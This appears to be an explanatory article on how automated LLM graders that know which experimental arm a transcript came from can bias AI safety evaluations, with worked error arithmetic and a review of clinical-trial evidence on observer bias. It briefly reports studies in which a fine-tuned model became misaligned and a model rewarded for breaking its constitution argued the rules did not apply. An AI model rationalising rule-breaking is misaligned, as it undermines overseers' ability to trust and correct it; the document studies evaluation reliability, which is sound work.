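# Unblinded automated graders and expectancy bias in AI safety evaluations

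## What automated graders are told, and how it can bias a comparison

An automated grader, often called a judge or an autograder, is a language model that reads another model's text and returns a score or a verdict. Most open-ended safety evaluations of AI systems now rely on one, because behaviours such as deception show up in free text that no simple rule can score. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) say that evaluators shifted to model graders because human evaluation is costly, and recommend treating these graders as fallible instruments.

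A grader is unblinded if its prompt also reveals which model or experimental group the text came from. Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A doctor who knows which patients got the new drug may rate them as healthier, and in trials where blinded and unblinded assessors rated the same patients, the unblinded ones tended to report larger benefits. In AI safety, an unblinded grader might likewise find more misbehaviour in a model whose description suggests that it misbehaves. Only experiments can show whether graders do this, but the effect a given amount of bias would have on a result can mostly be calculated.

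### A model, its baseline and a grader

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on a small set of examples of bad advice, and wants to know whether this made it misaligned more generally. The team puts the same questions to the fine-tuned model and to the baseline, which is the model before fine-tuning, and the two sets of transcripts form the arms of the experiment. A grader reads the transcripts and flags those that contain misaligned behaviour, and the team reports the difference between the two arms' rates of flagged transcripts.

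*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) collected ten replies to each of 44 prompts from every fine-tuned model and used Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model, to score each reply from 0 to 9. It counted scores below 3 as misaligned. The base model very rarely scored that low.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a model to follow a written constitution and then rewarded it for breaking the rules. Afterwards, in 92% of its harmful answers, the model argued in its reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same rewards. Both percentages depend on a grader's reading of the reasoning. Substantial grader error would still leave a gap when the measured difference is 58 points, but it might account for all of a five-point difference.

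### What the prompt may contain

A grader needs the transcript and some statement of what to look for. In practice its prompt can hold a good deal more:

- The transcript itself, sometimes with the model's private reasoning or a log of its actions.
- The user's request, without which a grader often cannot tell a refusal from a change of subject.
- The system prompt, meaning the developer's standing instructions to the model under test.
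- The rubric, which defines the behaviour and the scale.
- A reference answer, or some other statement of what the test was after. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), graders who rated the staging of audit scenarios received the hidden instruction behind each scenario.
- A condition label, which is any text that links the output to an arm or a type of test item. *ExplainRoute* (2026), an audit of AI programming tutors, gives its grader the name of the condition so that the grader can check whether the tutor followed the assigned strategy.
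- The name of the model that wrote the text.
- The stated consequences of the verdict. *Context Over Content* (2026) compared graders' verdicts with and without a statement that the model would face retraining, decommissioning or deployment.
- Earlier scores, from another grader or from a previous round.

Some of these items are evidence about the behaviour and others are only cues. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the correct verdict could change if the item changed but the model's conduct stayed the same. Swapping one model name for another leaves the transcript as misaligned as before, so the name is a cue. The system prompt is evidence, because a false statement may be a lie in a customer-service chat but harmless in a game whose instructions call for bluffing.

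Information that a grader needs to answer one question can bias its answer to another. In *ExplainRoute*, the grader needs the condition name to judge whether a tutor stuck to its strategy. The same grader also scores whether the tutor gave away the answer, and the condition name should not affect that score. Khursheed and colleagues used a grader during training that received the model's own constitution as its rubric. The constitutions differed between versions of the model, so the rubric identified the version.

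Deleting the label does not always hide which arm an output came from, and hiding it can take much more work. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real scientific requests to AI agents, graders received the task, the final answer, a digest of the agent's actions and read-only access to the files it produced. The researchers replaced directory names with codes, blacked out model names in the text and withheld the cost per token, since prices can identify a vendor. Writing style remained a possible clue, and they treated its influence as something to measure.

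In the study by Khursheed and colleagues, one grader sorted the models' explanations of their own preferences and was told, "Do not infer the model's constitution or condition." But some of those explanations cited the constitution outright, and the grader had to read them to sort them.

### Blinding, observer bias and expectancy bias

Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021), in *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, define blinding as keeping one or more of the parties involved in a study unaware of information that could influence its results. They list as many as eleven groups that a trial might blind, from patients to manuscript authors, and treat blinding as a matter of degree. When researchers asked trial authors what "double-blind" meant, they got 15 different working definitions, and respondents typically thought their own was the most common.

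The same confusion occurs in AI evaluation. *ExplainRoute* calls its grader blind because the grader doesn't see the expert's explanation of the correct answer, but the grader does see the condition name. A claim of blinding therefore means little unless it specifies what information was withheld. In a comparison between arms, the most important information to withhold is the arm, so "blinding" without qualification here means blinding to the arm.

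Explicit labels are easy to hide from graders. *HandsOnAid* (2026), which describes an offline first-aid assistant, had four graders score answers from seven configurations of the system. Each configuration appeared only under a scrambled identifier, and the identifiers were decoded when the scores were added up.

In clinical research, observer bias (also called detection bias or ascertainment bias) is systematic error that comes from assessors' conscious or unconscious predispositions. Expectancy bias is the narrower case in which the assessment shifts toward what the assessor has been led to expect. A grader that overrates long answers is biased even when the answers are unlabeled, but expectancy bias requires something in the prompt that creates the expectation.

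A language model grader shows expectancy bias if adding the words "fine-tuned on harmful data" to its prompt makes it more likely to return the verdict "misaligned" for the same transcript, whether or not it has anything like a human expectation. The added words could also make that verdict less likely. Human assessors who know the treatment sometimes overcompensate for the bias they fear in themselves, and a model trained on human writing, or trained to be even-handed, might do the same.

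Researchers have tested how author names, stated consequences and supplied answers affect automated graders. No one seems to have published an experiment that measures how grades change when the grader is told which arm of a safety study it is grading, so the size of the effect in the running example is unknown.

### The arithmetic of grader error

Let p_a be the true share of transcripts in arm a that contain misbehaviour. The grader's sensitivity in that arm, Se_a, is the share of those transcripts that it flags. Its specificity, Sp_a, is the share of clean transcripts that it leaves unflagged. The flagged transcripts are then a mixture of true cases that the grader caught and clean transcripts that it flagged by mistake:

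observed rate in arm a = p_a·Se_a + (1 − p_a)(1 − Sp_a)

Take first a grader with the same sensitivity and specificity in both arms. Write 1 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the baseline, and subtract one observed rate from the other. The false-alarm terms partly cancel, which leaves

observed difference = (Se + Sp − 1)(p₁ − p₀)

The factor in front is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags at random. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, it is 0.88, so a true difference of ten points is measured as 8.8. Error rates that are the same in both conditions make effects look smaller. They cannot create an effect where none exists, or reverse the sign of a real one unless the grader is worse than chance.

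Things change once the error depends on the arm. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives the general form in a paper on whether companies can trust automated evaluations enough to skip live experiments:

observed difference = (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1)(p₁ − p₀) + (Se₁ − Se₀)p₁ − (Sp₁ − Sp₀)(1 − p₁)

The last two terms can bias the comparison because they do not go to zero when the arms behave alike. They can create an apparent difference where there is none and, if they are large enough, outweigh a real one.

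The change in sensitivity is multiplied by p₁, the rate of misbehaviour, and the change in specificity by 1 − p₁. Most misbehaviour that safety researchers look for is rare, so the change in specificity usually has more weight. If one transcript in ten is misaligned, a five-point change in sensitivity moves the result by half a point, while a five-point change in specificity moves it by four and a half. For rare behaviours, the main danger is therefore that a label will lead the grader to flag innocent transcripts.

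This algebra is not new. Crayton (2026) points out in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* that epidemiologists call the problem differential misclassification and have written about it since the 1950s. He objects that studies with automatic scorers usually report one pooled accuracy figure, which does not bear directly on the difference they claim.

### A false difference between identical models

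In a hypothetical version of the earlier fine-tuning example, the training has no effect, and both arms misbehave in exactly 10% of transcripts. The grader catches 90% of true cases in either arm. Its specificity is 0.98 on the baseline, but the prompt names the arm, and specificity drops to 0.93 on transcripts labelled as coming from the fine-tuned model. With 1,000 transcripts per arm, the expected counts are as follows.

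| | Baseline | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with misbehaviour | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Clean transcripts | 900 | 900 |
| Of these, flagged by mistake | 18 | 63 |
| Observed rate | 10.8% | 15.3% |

The label has added 45 false alarms, so the team sees a difference of 4.5 points. A standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.003 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.6 to 7.4 points, which is statistically significant by the usual standards. The team would report that fine-tuning raised misaligned behaviour by more than 40% in relative terms, even though the entire increase came from the grader's false alarms.

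Collecting more transcripts makes a false finding more likely. The false difference would reach significance in about one study in six with 100 transcripts per arm, and about 85% of the time with 1,000. With 10,000, it would almost always be significant, with a confidence interval of about 3.6 to 5.4 points even though the true difference is zero. A larger sample reduces random error but not the effect of the label, which is systematic. Averaging several runs of the same grader on each transcript has the same limitation.

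The usual check on a grader, its overall accuracy, probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. This grader gives the right verdict on 97.2% of baseline transcripts and 92.7% of the others, or about 95% overall, which most teams would be happy with.

Real data contain errors of this sort, though the known cases do not come from labels. Crayton asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists, then sent follow-up prompts that applied varying amounts of pressure. A pipeline of rules and a model grader marked each reply that made an unsupported claim. In an audit of 288 replies, the pipeline had an F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

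Crayton then compared prompts on 300 matched pairs of model and question. In the pipeline's grades, a follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral one. In the grades of a separate rater, also a language model, the rise was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The pipeline's estimate was 7.0 points higher than the rater's, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8, but no human checked either set of grades. This matched comparison is stronger evidence than the audit, which had only 48 replies per prompt and found no statistically significant difference in false-positive rates.

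*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example that is closer to a true null and includes human scores. It uses 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.47), but the average scores from a panel of six language models differed significantly (p = 0.00019). The panel had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06, on a scale from 1 to 5.

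The common practice of checking agreement with human raters on a sample would not have revealed the problem. On 30 essays per topic, the panel's agreement with the human raters reached a weighted kappa of 0.66, conventionally called "substantial". In Arawjo's simulations of rating scales, false positives were most common at values between 0.80 and 0.90 on several measures of agreement. A plausible reason is that a very consistent grader adds little noise, so even a small bias can produce a statistically significant result.

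Arawjo's panel could identify each essay's topic from the text, without being told. A grader may likewise react to a fine-tuned model's style without seeing a label. Blinding removes the error caused by the label, but a blinded comparison can still be biased by other grading errors that differ between arms.

### A real gain that looks like a loss

Schultzberg's own example runs in the opposite direction. A company changes its AI support agent, and a grader decides whether each reply resolves the customer's ticket correctly. The grader's sensitivity here is the share of good replies that it recognises. The old agent truly succeeds on 63% of tickets and the new one on 65%, a gain of 2.0 percentage points.

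The grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the old agent, which gives an observed success rate of 58.55%. Its sensitivity drops to 0.87 on the new agent, perhaps because the replies are in an unfamiliar style. This gives an observed rate of 58.30%, so the company sees a loss of 0.25 points.

The general formula explains why the gain disappears. Ordinary grader error shrinks it from 2.0 points to 1.7. The three-point loss of sensitivity applies to the 65% of replies that are good, so it removes a further 0.03 × 0.65, or 1.95 points. Sensitivity matters much more here than it did for rare misbehaviour because good replies are common. Schultzberg chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them on a real grader, but few validation studies would detect a three-point loss of sensitivity.

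He also works out what the company could conclude if it knew only that the grader's sensitivity and specificity differed between the arms by no more than three points. The true effect could then lie anywhere from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2. More tickets would not narrow that range, but human labels on a sample of replies from both versions could, because the company could then estimate the grader's accuracy separately in each arm.

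A safety team could miss a real improvement in the same way. Suppose new training cuts misbehaviour from 10% to 8%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 on both models. If its specificity is 0.98 on the old model and 0.95 on the new one, the observed rate rises from 10.8% to 11.8%, and the team may abandon the training.

### When every transcript gets the same cue

Some cues appear in both arms. For example, a prompt might describe every transcript as the product of an audit for dangerous models, which might make the grader harsher on all of them. If the extra harshness is equal in the two arms, it distorts the absolute rates far more than the difference between them.

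The formula for a single arm shows why. With equal error in both arms, it can be rewritten as (Se + Sp − 1)p_a + (1 − Sp). The last term, 1 − Sp, is the false-alarm rate. It is added in full to both observed rates, however rare the behaviour is, and cancels when the team subtracts one rate from the other.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how a grader's errors distort a single measured rate. In their example, a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. Rates of misbehaviour are usually low, so safety evaluations typically overstate them.

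Suppose the true rates of misbehavior are 1% for the baseline and 5% for the fine-tuned model, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.93 in both arms. The observed rates are then about 7.8% and 11.2%, so the baseline's observed rate is nearly eight times its true rate. The difference between the arms is much less distorted, at 3.3 points instead of 4. The ratio is still badly distorted, because the fine-tuned model misbehaves five times as often as the baseline but its observed rate is only 1.4 times as high.

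All of this depends on the bias being the same in both arms, which is hard to know in advance. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a prompt wrapper designed to make clinical AI models safer. Two graders, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same 3,534 responses. GPT-5.4-nano was far harsher. It labelled 1,147 responses unsafe that Sonnet passed, while Sonnet labelled only 15 unsafe that GPT-5.4-nano passed.

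On 1,200 matched pairs, the measured reduction in unsafe answers from the wrapper was 24.7 points with GPT-5.4-nano as the grader and 13.1 points with Sonnet. The two graders' absolute rates differed widely, but the choice of grader changed only the size of the reduction, not its direction.

Comparisons between the clinical models were less reliable. GPT-5.4-nano's unsafe rate exceeded Sonnet's by 54 points when Gemini 3.5 Flash was the grader, but by less than 5 when Grok 4.3 was. The choice of grader would change the measured safety gap between the two models by about 49 points, and subtracting one model's rate from the other's would not remove this effect.

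## Clinical trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors rated the same patients

Medical researchers have measured expectancy bias in human assessors, but no one has yet measured it in automated graders. In a few clinical trials, two assessors rated the same patients, and only one of them knew which treatment each patient had received. A consistent gap between their ratings is an estimate of how much that knowledge affects the ratings.

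*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected trials of this kind with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a wound had healed. Two companion reviews covered other types of outcome. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2013) covered scores, such as the severity of an illness, and *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) covered the time until an event, such as a fracture healing.

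### Why the same patients matter

Comparing the average results of trials with and without blinded assessors is easier than having both kinds of assessor rate the same patients, but the trials may differ in other ways. Those with blinded assessors may also be larger and better run, and either difference could change the measured benefit of a treatment. Such comparisons have often found little bias on average, and it is hard to tell whether the bias is small or other differences between the trials mask it.

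When a blinded and an unblinded assessor rate the same patients, most of those other differences disappear. The treatment's true effect is the same for both assessors, so it cancels when their results are compared. The patients' expectations largely cancel too, because a patient who knows she got the new drug may describe her symptoms more cheerfully, but she does so to both assessors.

The reviewers excluded trials in which the assessors could see each other's results and trials in which the blinding had plainly failed, for instance because X-rays showed a ceramic material that only the experimental group had received. They also excluded trials in which a blinded committee only reviewed verdicts that unblinded clinicians had already given, since such a committee often knows the first verdict.

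A language model suits this design better than a clinician because the same model can grade a transcript twice, with and without the label, and retains no memory of the first grading that could affect the second. A clinical trial needs two assessors, who may differ in ways other than whether they know the treatment.

### How the reviews measure bias

For yes-or-no outcomes the measure is the ratio of odds ratios. The odds of failure in a group are the number of patients who failed divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio divides the treated group's odds by the control group's. If the treatment helps, the odds ratio is below 1. The reviewers calculated it twice for each trial and divided:

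ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors / odds ratio from blinded assessors

Take a hypothetical trial of a wound dressing, with 100 patients in each group, in which "failure" means that the wound has not healed.

| | Failures among 100 treated | Failures among 100 controls | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded assessor | 40 | 50 | (40/60) / (50/50) = 0.67 |
| Unblinded assessor | 30 | 50 | (30/70) / (50/50) = 0.43 |

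The ratio of odds ratios is 0.43/0.67, or 0.64. When the outcome counted is a bad one, a value below 1 means the unblinded assessor made the treatment look better. Here the unblinded assessor called ten more treated wounds healed than the blinded assessor did. If they agreed about everyone else, they agreed on 95% of the patients, but the apparent benefit doubled from 10 percentage points to 20.

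Scores on a scale require a different measure, because one trial may use a 10-point scale and another a 100-point scale. The standardised effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely patients' scores vary. The reviewers calculated blinded and unblinded effect sizes, using the standard deviation of the blinded ratings for both, then subtracted the blinded effect size from the unblinded one.

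Suppose higher scores mean worse symptoms and the standard deviation is 10 points. The blinded assessor scores the treated group 3.4 points below the controls, an effect size of −0.34. The unblinded assessor scores it 5.7 points below, an effect size of −0.57. The difference in effect size is −0.23, so the unblinded estimate is larger than the blinded one by 0.23/0.34, or 68%.

A common approximation converts a difference in effect size to a ratio of odds ratios by multiplying the difference by π/√3 (about 1.81) and taking the exponential. A difference of −0.23 becomes a ratio of about 0.66.

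### What the three reviews found

The two worked examples above use invented patients, with figures chosen to match the reviews' pooled results. The table gives those results in full. I² is the share of the variation between trials that is not due to chance.

| Outcome | Trials | Measure | Pooled result (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 (4,391 patients) | Ratio of odds ratios | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | 45% |
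| Score on a scale | 16 (2,854 patients) | Difference in effect size | −0.23 (−0.40 to −0.06) | 46% |
| Time to event, all trials | 11 (1,969 patients) | Ratio of hazard ratios | 0.88 (0.69 to 1.12) | 44% |
| Time to event, new treatment against a standard control | 7 | Ratio of hazard ratios | 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) | 24% |
| Time to event, oral against intravenous form of one drug | 4 | Ratio of hazard ratios | 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82) | – |

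In the trials with yes-or-no outcomes, unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. The unblinded result was more favourable in 15 of the 21 trials. Most of these trials tested surgery or another procedure, and most outcomes called for judgement, such as how severe a patient's angina was.

The size of the bias is less certain than its direction. Twelve of the trials had data that paired the two ratings for each patient, which allows a more precise calculation. Their pooled ratio was 0.76, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.94, which is a smaller bias than the main estimate, though the two intervals overlap substantially.

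For scores on a scale, the 68% exaggeration has an interval from 14% to 230%. The interval is so wide because the percentage is one uncertain number divided by another. The difference of −0.23 is easier to interpret alongside a particular treatment effect. It would inflate a large effect of −0.8 by 29% and more than double a small effect of −0.2.

The time-to-event result needs the most care. It is based on hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups. Across all eleven trials the ratio was 0.88, and its interval included 1. People who cite this review usually give the ratio of 0.73, an exaggeration of 27%, which comes from only seven of those trials. The reviewers thought a single average across all eleven made little sense, because the bias in the other four seemed to run the opposite way.

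Those four trials compared oral and intravenous forms of the same drug for cytomegalovirus retinitis, a viral infection of the eye. The oral form was the experimental treatment, but the unblinded assessors tended to favour the intravenous control. One of the 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes was also of this type, and its ratio was extreme in the reversed direction. Hróbjartsson and colleagues left that ratio unchanged in their main analysis. Had they counted it as bias toward the expected winner, their pooled ratio would have been 0.57 instead of 0.64.

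### The multiple sclerosis trial

The best-known trial with both kinds of assessor tested treatments for progressive multiple sclerosis. *The Canadian cooperative trial of cyclophosphamide and plasma exchange* enrolled 168 patients at nine university centres, all of whom had become measurably more disabled over the previous year. One group of 55 received intravenous cyclophosphamide, which suppresses the immune system, with the steroid prednisone. A second group of 57 took both drugs by mouth and had weekly plasma exchange, which replaces the liquid part of the blood. The other 56 received placebo drugs and sham plasma exchange.

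At every assessment, a blinded neurologist and an unblinded one both examined the patient. The trial's main analysis used the blinded ratings, and neither treatment did better than placebo. *The impact of blinding on the results* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 2001; first published in 1994) compared the two sets of ratings. The unblinded neurologists' scores showed a statistically significant benefit for the plasma exchange group at 6, 12 and 24 months, but the blinded neurologists' scores did not.

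The researchers also checked whether patients' own beliefs mattered. In the plasma exchange and placebo groups, patients who had guessed their treatment correctly fared about the same as those who had not, both in the time until treatment failed and in the proportions who improved or got worse. Noseworthy and colleagues concluded that blinding the physicians had prevented a false positive. If only unblinded neurologists had rated the patients, the researchers might well have recommended a burdensome procedure that did nothing.

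The trial is weaker evidence of bias than its reputation suggests, though. That only one set of scores reached significance does not necessarily mean the two sets differed significantly from each other. When Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared them directly on a yes-or-no outcome, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.81, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.61. Changing the verdict on two of 140 patients would have removed the difference. But their method combined the two treatment groups, which would dilute a bias that affected only plasma exchange.

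The apparent benefit was inconsistent over time and appeared only for plasma exchange, not for cyclophosphamide. Knowing that a patient was on an active treatment was therefore evidently not enough to improve the scores. The neurologists may have had higher hopes for plasma exchange, or the difference may have been partly due to chance. The trial shows how observer bias could reverse a conclusion, but the evidence that such bias is common comes from the pooled results.

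### The updated analysis

A later analysis updated this work with searches up to 2024, bringing the total to 66 trials and 9,451 patients. It included both trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors rated the same patients and trials that allocated patients to separate subtrials, one with blinded assessment and one without. It analyzed yes-or-no outcomes and scales together, expressing both as ratios of odds ratios.

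The pooled ratio was 0.71, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.92, so unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by 29% on average. This figure comes from the 43 trials (7,055 patients) that had the necessary data. Estimating the missing results for the other 23 trials did not change it much. The update includes trials from the earlier reviews, so it isn't an independent replication, but its estimate is similar to theirs and is based on more than twice as many trials.

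Bias was larger in trials of treatments other than drugs, where the ratio was 0.62 (0.46 to 0.84), and in trials with industry funding, where it was 0.57 (0.37 to 0.88), though both intervals overlap the one for all 43 trials. Surgeons and therapists may be more invested in a technique than physicians are in a drug, and a sponsor's hopes may influence the raters, but these explanations are guesses.

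### How a few patients can distort a trial

In the trials with yes-or-no outcomes, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that unblinded assessors rated both treated and control patients more favorably than blinded assessors did. In the control groups, unblinded assessors recorded 563 failures and blinded assessors recorded 686 (18% fewer when unblinded). In the treated groups, the counts were 421 and 649 (35% fewer).

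Unblinded assessors recorded 65% as many failures as blinded ones in the treated groups and 82% as many in the control groups. This extra optimism about treated patients distorted the relative risk, meaning the treated group's failure rate divided by the control group's. Equal optimism about both groups would have left it unchanged. The unblinded relative risk was therefore about 0.79 times the blinded one (0.65/0.82). The reviewers' pooled ratio of relative risks, which weights each trial separately, was almost the same at 0.78. Error that differs between arms in this way can create a false difference between a fine-tuned model and its baseline.

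In the median trial, changing the ratings of only 2.5 patients, or 3% of those assessed, would have made the blinded and unblinded results equal. The two assessors disagreed on far more patients than that, a median of 22% in the trials with data, so most of the disagreements must have offset one another.

The usual explanation is that assessors hope for or expect a certain result, and that this sways their judgement in borderline cases. They might count a nearly closed wound as healed on a treated leg but as open on an untreated one. Assessors disagreed about a median of 28% of treated patients but only 16% of controls. This fits the explanation reasonably well, because knowledge of the treatment seems to have mattered most when patients received the new treatment, which assessors may have hoped would work.

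Nobody measured what the assessors hoped or expected. The reviewers instead scored each trial on how much judgement the outcome required, how involved the unblinded assessor was in the trial, and how easily unblinded patients could influence the result. To guard against bias, they had colleagues do most of the scoring from copies of the trial reports with the relevant results blanked out.

None of the three scores predicted the size of the bias in either the 2012 or the 2013 review. Outcomes that required more judgement showed more bias, with a ratio of 0.55 for the most subjective yes-or-no outcomes against 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The update included more trials and also found no significant association. These results count somewhat against the usual explanation that assessors' hopes cause the bias, although a 1-to-5 score for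 an assessor's involvement is only a crude measure of hope.

The retinitis trials are probably better evidence that expectation matters. Physicians may well expect less from a capsule than from an infusion of the same drug, and the bias in these trials was against the capsule, which was the new treatment. A general preference for new treatments would have biased the ratings in its favor. However, there were only four trials, all of one disease, and the confidence interval for their pooled ratio just includes 1.

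Careful, consistent assessors can still be biased. In the review of measurement scales, the trial with the largest bias used a scale with high agreement between raters (an intraclass correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore warn against training unblinded assessors to agree with one another as a substitute for blinding them. Arawjo's panel of essay graders showed that the same caution applies to language models.

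### Trials with little or no bias

For yes-or-no outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Small trials can produce extreme ratios by chance, but chance doesn't explain all of the spread. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suspect that some trials had neutral assessors and others had strongly predisposed ones, in which case the bias in the second group would be much larger than the average. They therefore advise against using the pooled figure to correct a trial that had only unblinded assessors. It would be an even worse correction for a language model.

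The bias seems to be small in cancer drug trials. In *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, Funada, Luo and colleagues (2023) compared assessments by local doctors, who knew the treatment, with separate assessments of the same outcomes by central reviewers. For time to cancer progression or death, the ratio of hazard ratios was 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) in 92 trial reports. For whether tumours shrank, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.00 (0.91 to 1.09) in 74 reports.

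One likely reason is that the assessors apply published criteria to the size of tumours on scans, which requires less judgement than a neurological examination. Industry paid for 93% of these trials, so industry funding does not by itself produce a large bias. However, 42 of the 114 reports did not make clear whether the central reviewers were blinded. If some reviewers knew which treatment patients had received, the two sets of ratings would be more alike than if all the reviewers had been blinded.

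Even within one trial, the two assessments may differ in more than blinding. The reviewers looked for five such problems, including a long gap between the assessments, assessors from different professions and different methods of examination. All 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes had at least one. The results did not clearly depend on which problems a trial had, but with so few trials a moderate influence would be hard to detect.

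*Enhancing open clinical trials through blinded evaluations* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 pairs of blinded and unblinded ratings from 11 patients in a small trial of a treatment for diabetic foot infections. The assessors disagreed on eight pairs, and in six of those the unblinded rating was the one that favoured the new treatment. But the unblinded investigators examined the foot itself, while the blinded ones worked mainly from photographs and could not see into deep wounds. The researchers excluded four other patients for that reason, and the photographs probably explain some of the disagreement in the remaining 11.

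Trials with both kinds of assessor are also rare, and they may not be typical. The 2012 review found 25 eligible trials among 537 publications, and only six of those trials had published usable results from both assessors. The reviewers got most of the remaining results by writing to the researchers. An unblinded assessor who knows that a blinded colleague will rate the same patient might take extra care, in which case bias in ordinary unblinded trials would be larger than these reviews found. On the other hand, researchers may add a second assessor when they fear that an outcome is easy to bias.

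*The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later systematic review, weighed these problems and rated the certainty of the within-trial evidence on yes-or-no outcomes as moderate, higher than for comparisons between separate trials. Selective reporting remains a concern for both kinds of evidence. Only 62% of the cancer trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors to judge progression published both results, and a team that saw the two results disagree would have had a reason to publish just one.

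## Comparisons between separate blinded and unblinded studies

Few trials have both a blinded and an unblinded assessor rate the same patients, so most research on blinding compares separate trials. These comparisons cover many more treatments and medical conditions, and the most careful of them found no average bias from unblinded assessors. That finding is hard to reconcile with the trials that used both kinds of assessor, in which unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by roughly 30%.

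### How the comparison works

A meta-analysis pools the results of several trials on the same question. If only some of those trials used blinded assessors, researchers can pool the blinded and unblinded trials separately and divide the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one. A ratio below 1 again means that the unblinded trials reported larger benefits. A meta-epidemiological study averages these ratios over many meta-analyses.

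Suppose ten trials have tested a drug for depression. The pooled odds ratio for remaining depressed is 0.80 in the six trials with blinded assessors and 0.60 in the four with unblinded assessors, so the ratio of the unblinded to the blinded odds ratio is 0.75. The unblinded assessors may have favoured the drug, but those four trials may also have used a higher dose or lost track of more patients. Comparing trials within one meta-analysis keeps the treatment and the outcome roughly constant, but not much else. Averaging over many meta-analyses evens out random differences between trials, but not differences that regularly accompany a lack of blinding.

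### The MetaBLIND study

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The project, known as MetaBLIND, considered the blinding of patients, care providers and assessors separately, whereas many earlier studies had only considered whether a trial was reported as "double-blind". The researchers included Hróbjartsson, who had led the reviews of paired ratings.

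To isolate the effect of blinding assessors, the study used 46 meta-analyses (397 trials) of outcomes that require some judgement. About half of the trials had blinded assessors. The average ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.86 to 1.18. The interval includes an average exaggeration of up to about 14%, but not one of 29% or 36%.

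The paired ratings are also imprecise, and both results could be consistent with a true average exaggeration of around 10%. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A rough test of the difference between MetaBLIND's 1.01 and the 0.71 from the updated analysis of trials with both kinds of assessment gives a p-value of about 0.02.

Moustgaard and colleagues did not expect this result and were unsure whether it meant that blinding matters less than people think or that their method was too weak to detect the bias. They advised trialists to keep blinding until someone replicated the study.

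### Other reviews of separate trials

*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) had earlier combined four meta-epidemiological studies of assessor blinding and found almost the same average, 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13). Those studies mixed objective and subjective outcomes. Page and colleagues reported substantial bias for subjective outcomes alone.

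The review's estimates for subjective outcomes are the ones that Hróbjartsson and colleagues obtained from paired ratings, while its estimate for mixed outcomes comes from separate trials. The difference between these estimates could therefore be due to the type of outcome, the type of comparison or both, so it does not establish that the bias appears only when an outcome requires judgement.

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, found more bias in comparisons between separate trials. Their average for yes-or-no outcomes was 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96), from 12 studies covering 1,579 trials. They rated its certainty as low because the estimate was imprecise and nearly all the studies were at risk of bias, mostly from confounding and selective reporting. The only estimate adjusted for other flaws in the trials, from the MetaBLIND data, was 1.04 (0.88 to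 1.22), and they rated its certainty as very low.

For comparisons within trials, the reviewers pooled three studies and got 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), with moderate certainty. This is much closer to 1 than the 0.64 in the 2012 review, probably in part because one of the three studies covered tumour response in cancer trials, where assessors follow stricter criteria. The certainty ratings are for a bias of at least 10%, the smallest the reviewers thought mattered. They were more confident that some bias exists than that it is this large.

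Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, matched trials more closely than the other studies did. They compared blinded and unblinded trials only if the trials tested the same drug at the same daily dose against the same type of control, and also grouped them by patient age, registration and other features. Across 858 trials, the ratio for unblinded assessors was 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07).

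That is the most precise estimate from separate trials, but it concerns side effects. Patients and their doctors report most side effects themselves, so an outside assessor may have little to judge. Some trials may also have blinded their assessors only to the outcomes that measured benefit. When patients were unblinded, the ratio was 0.68 (0.53 to 0.88), meaning that those trials found less harm from the drugs.

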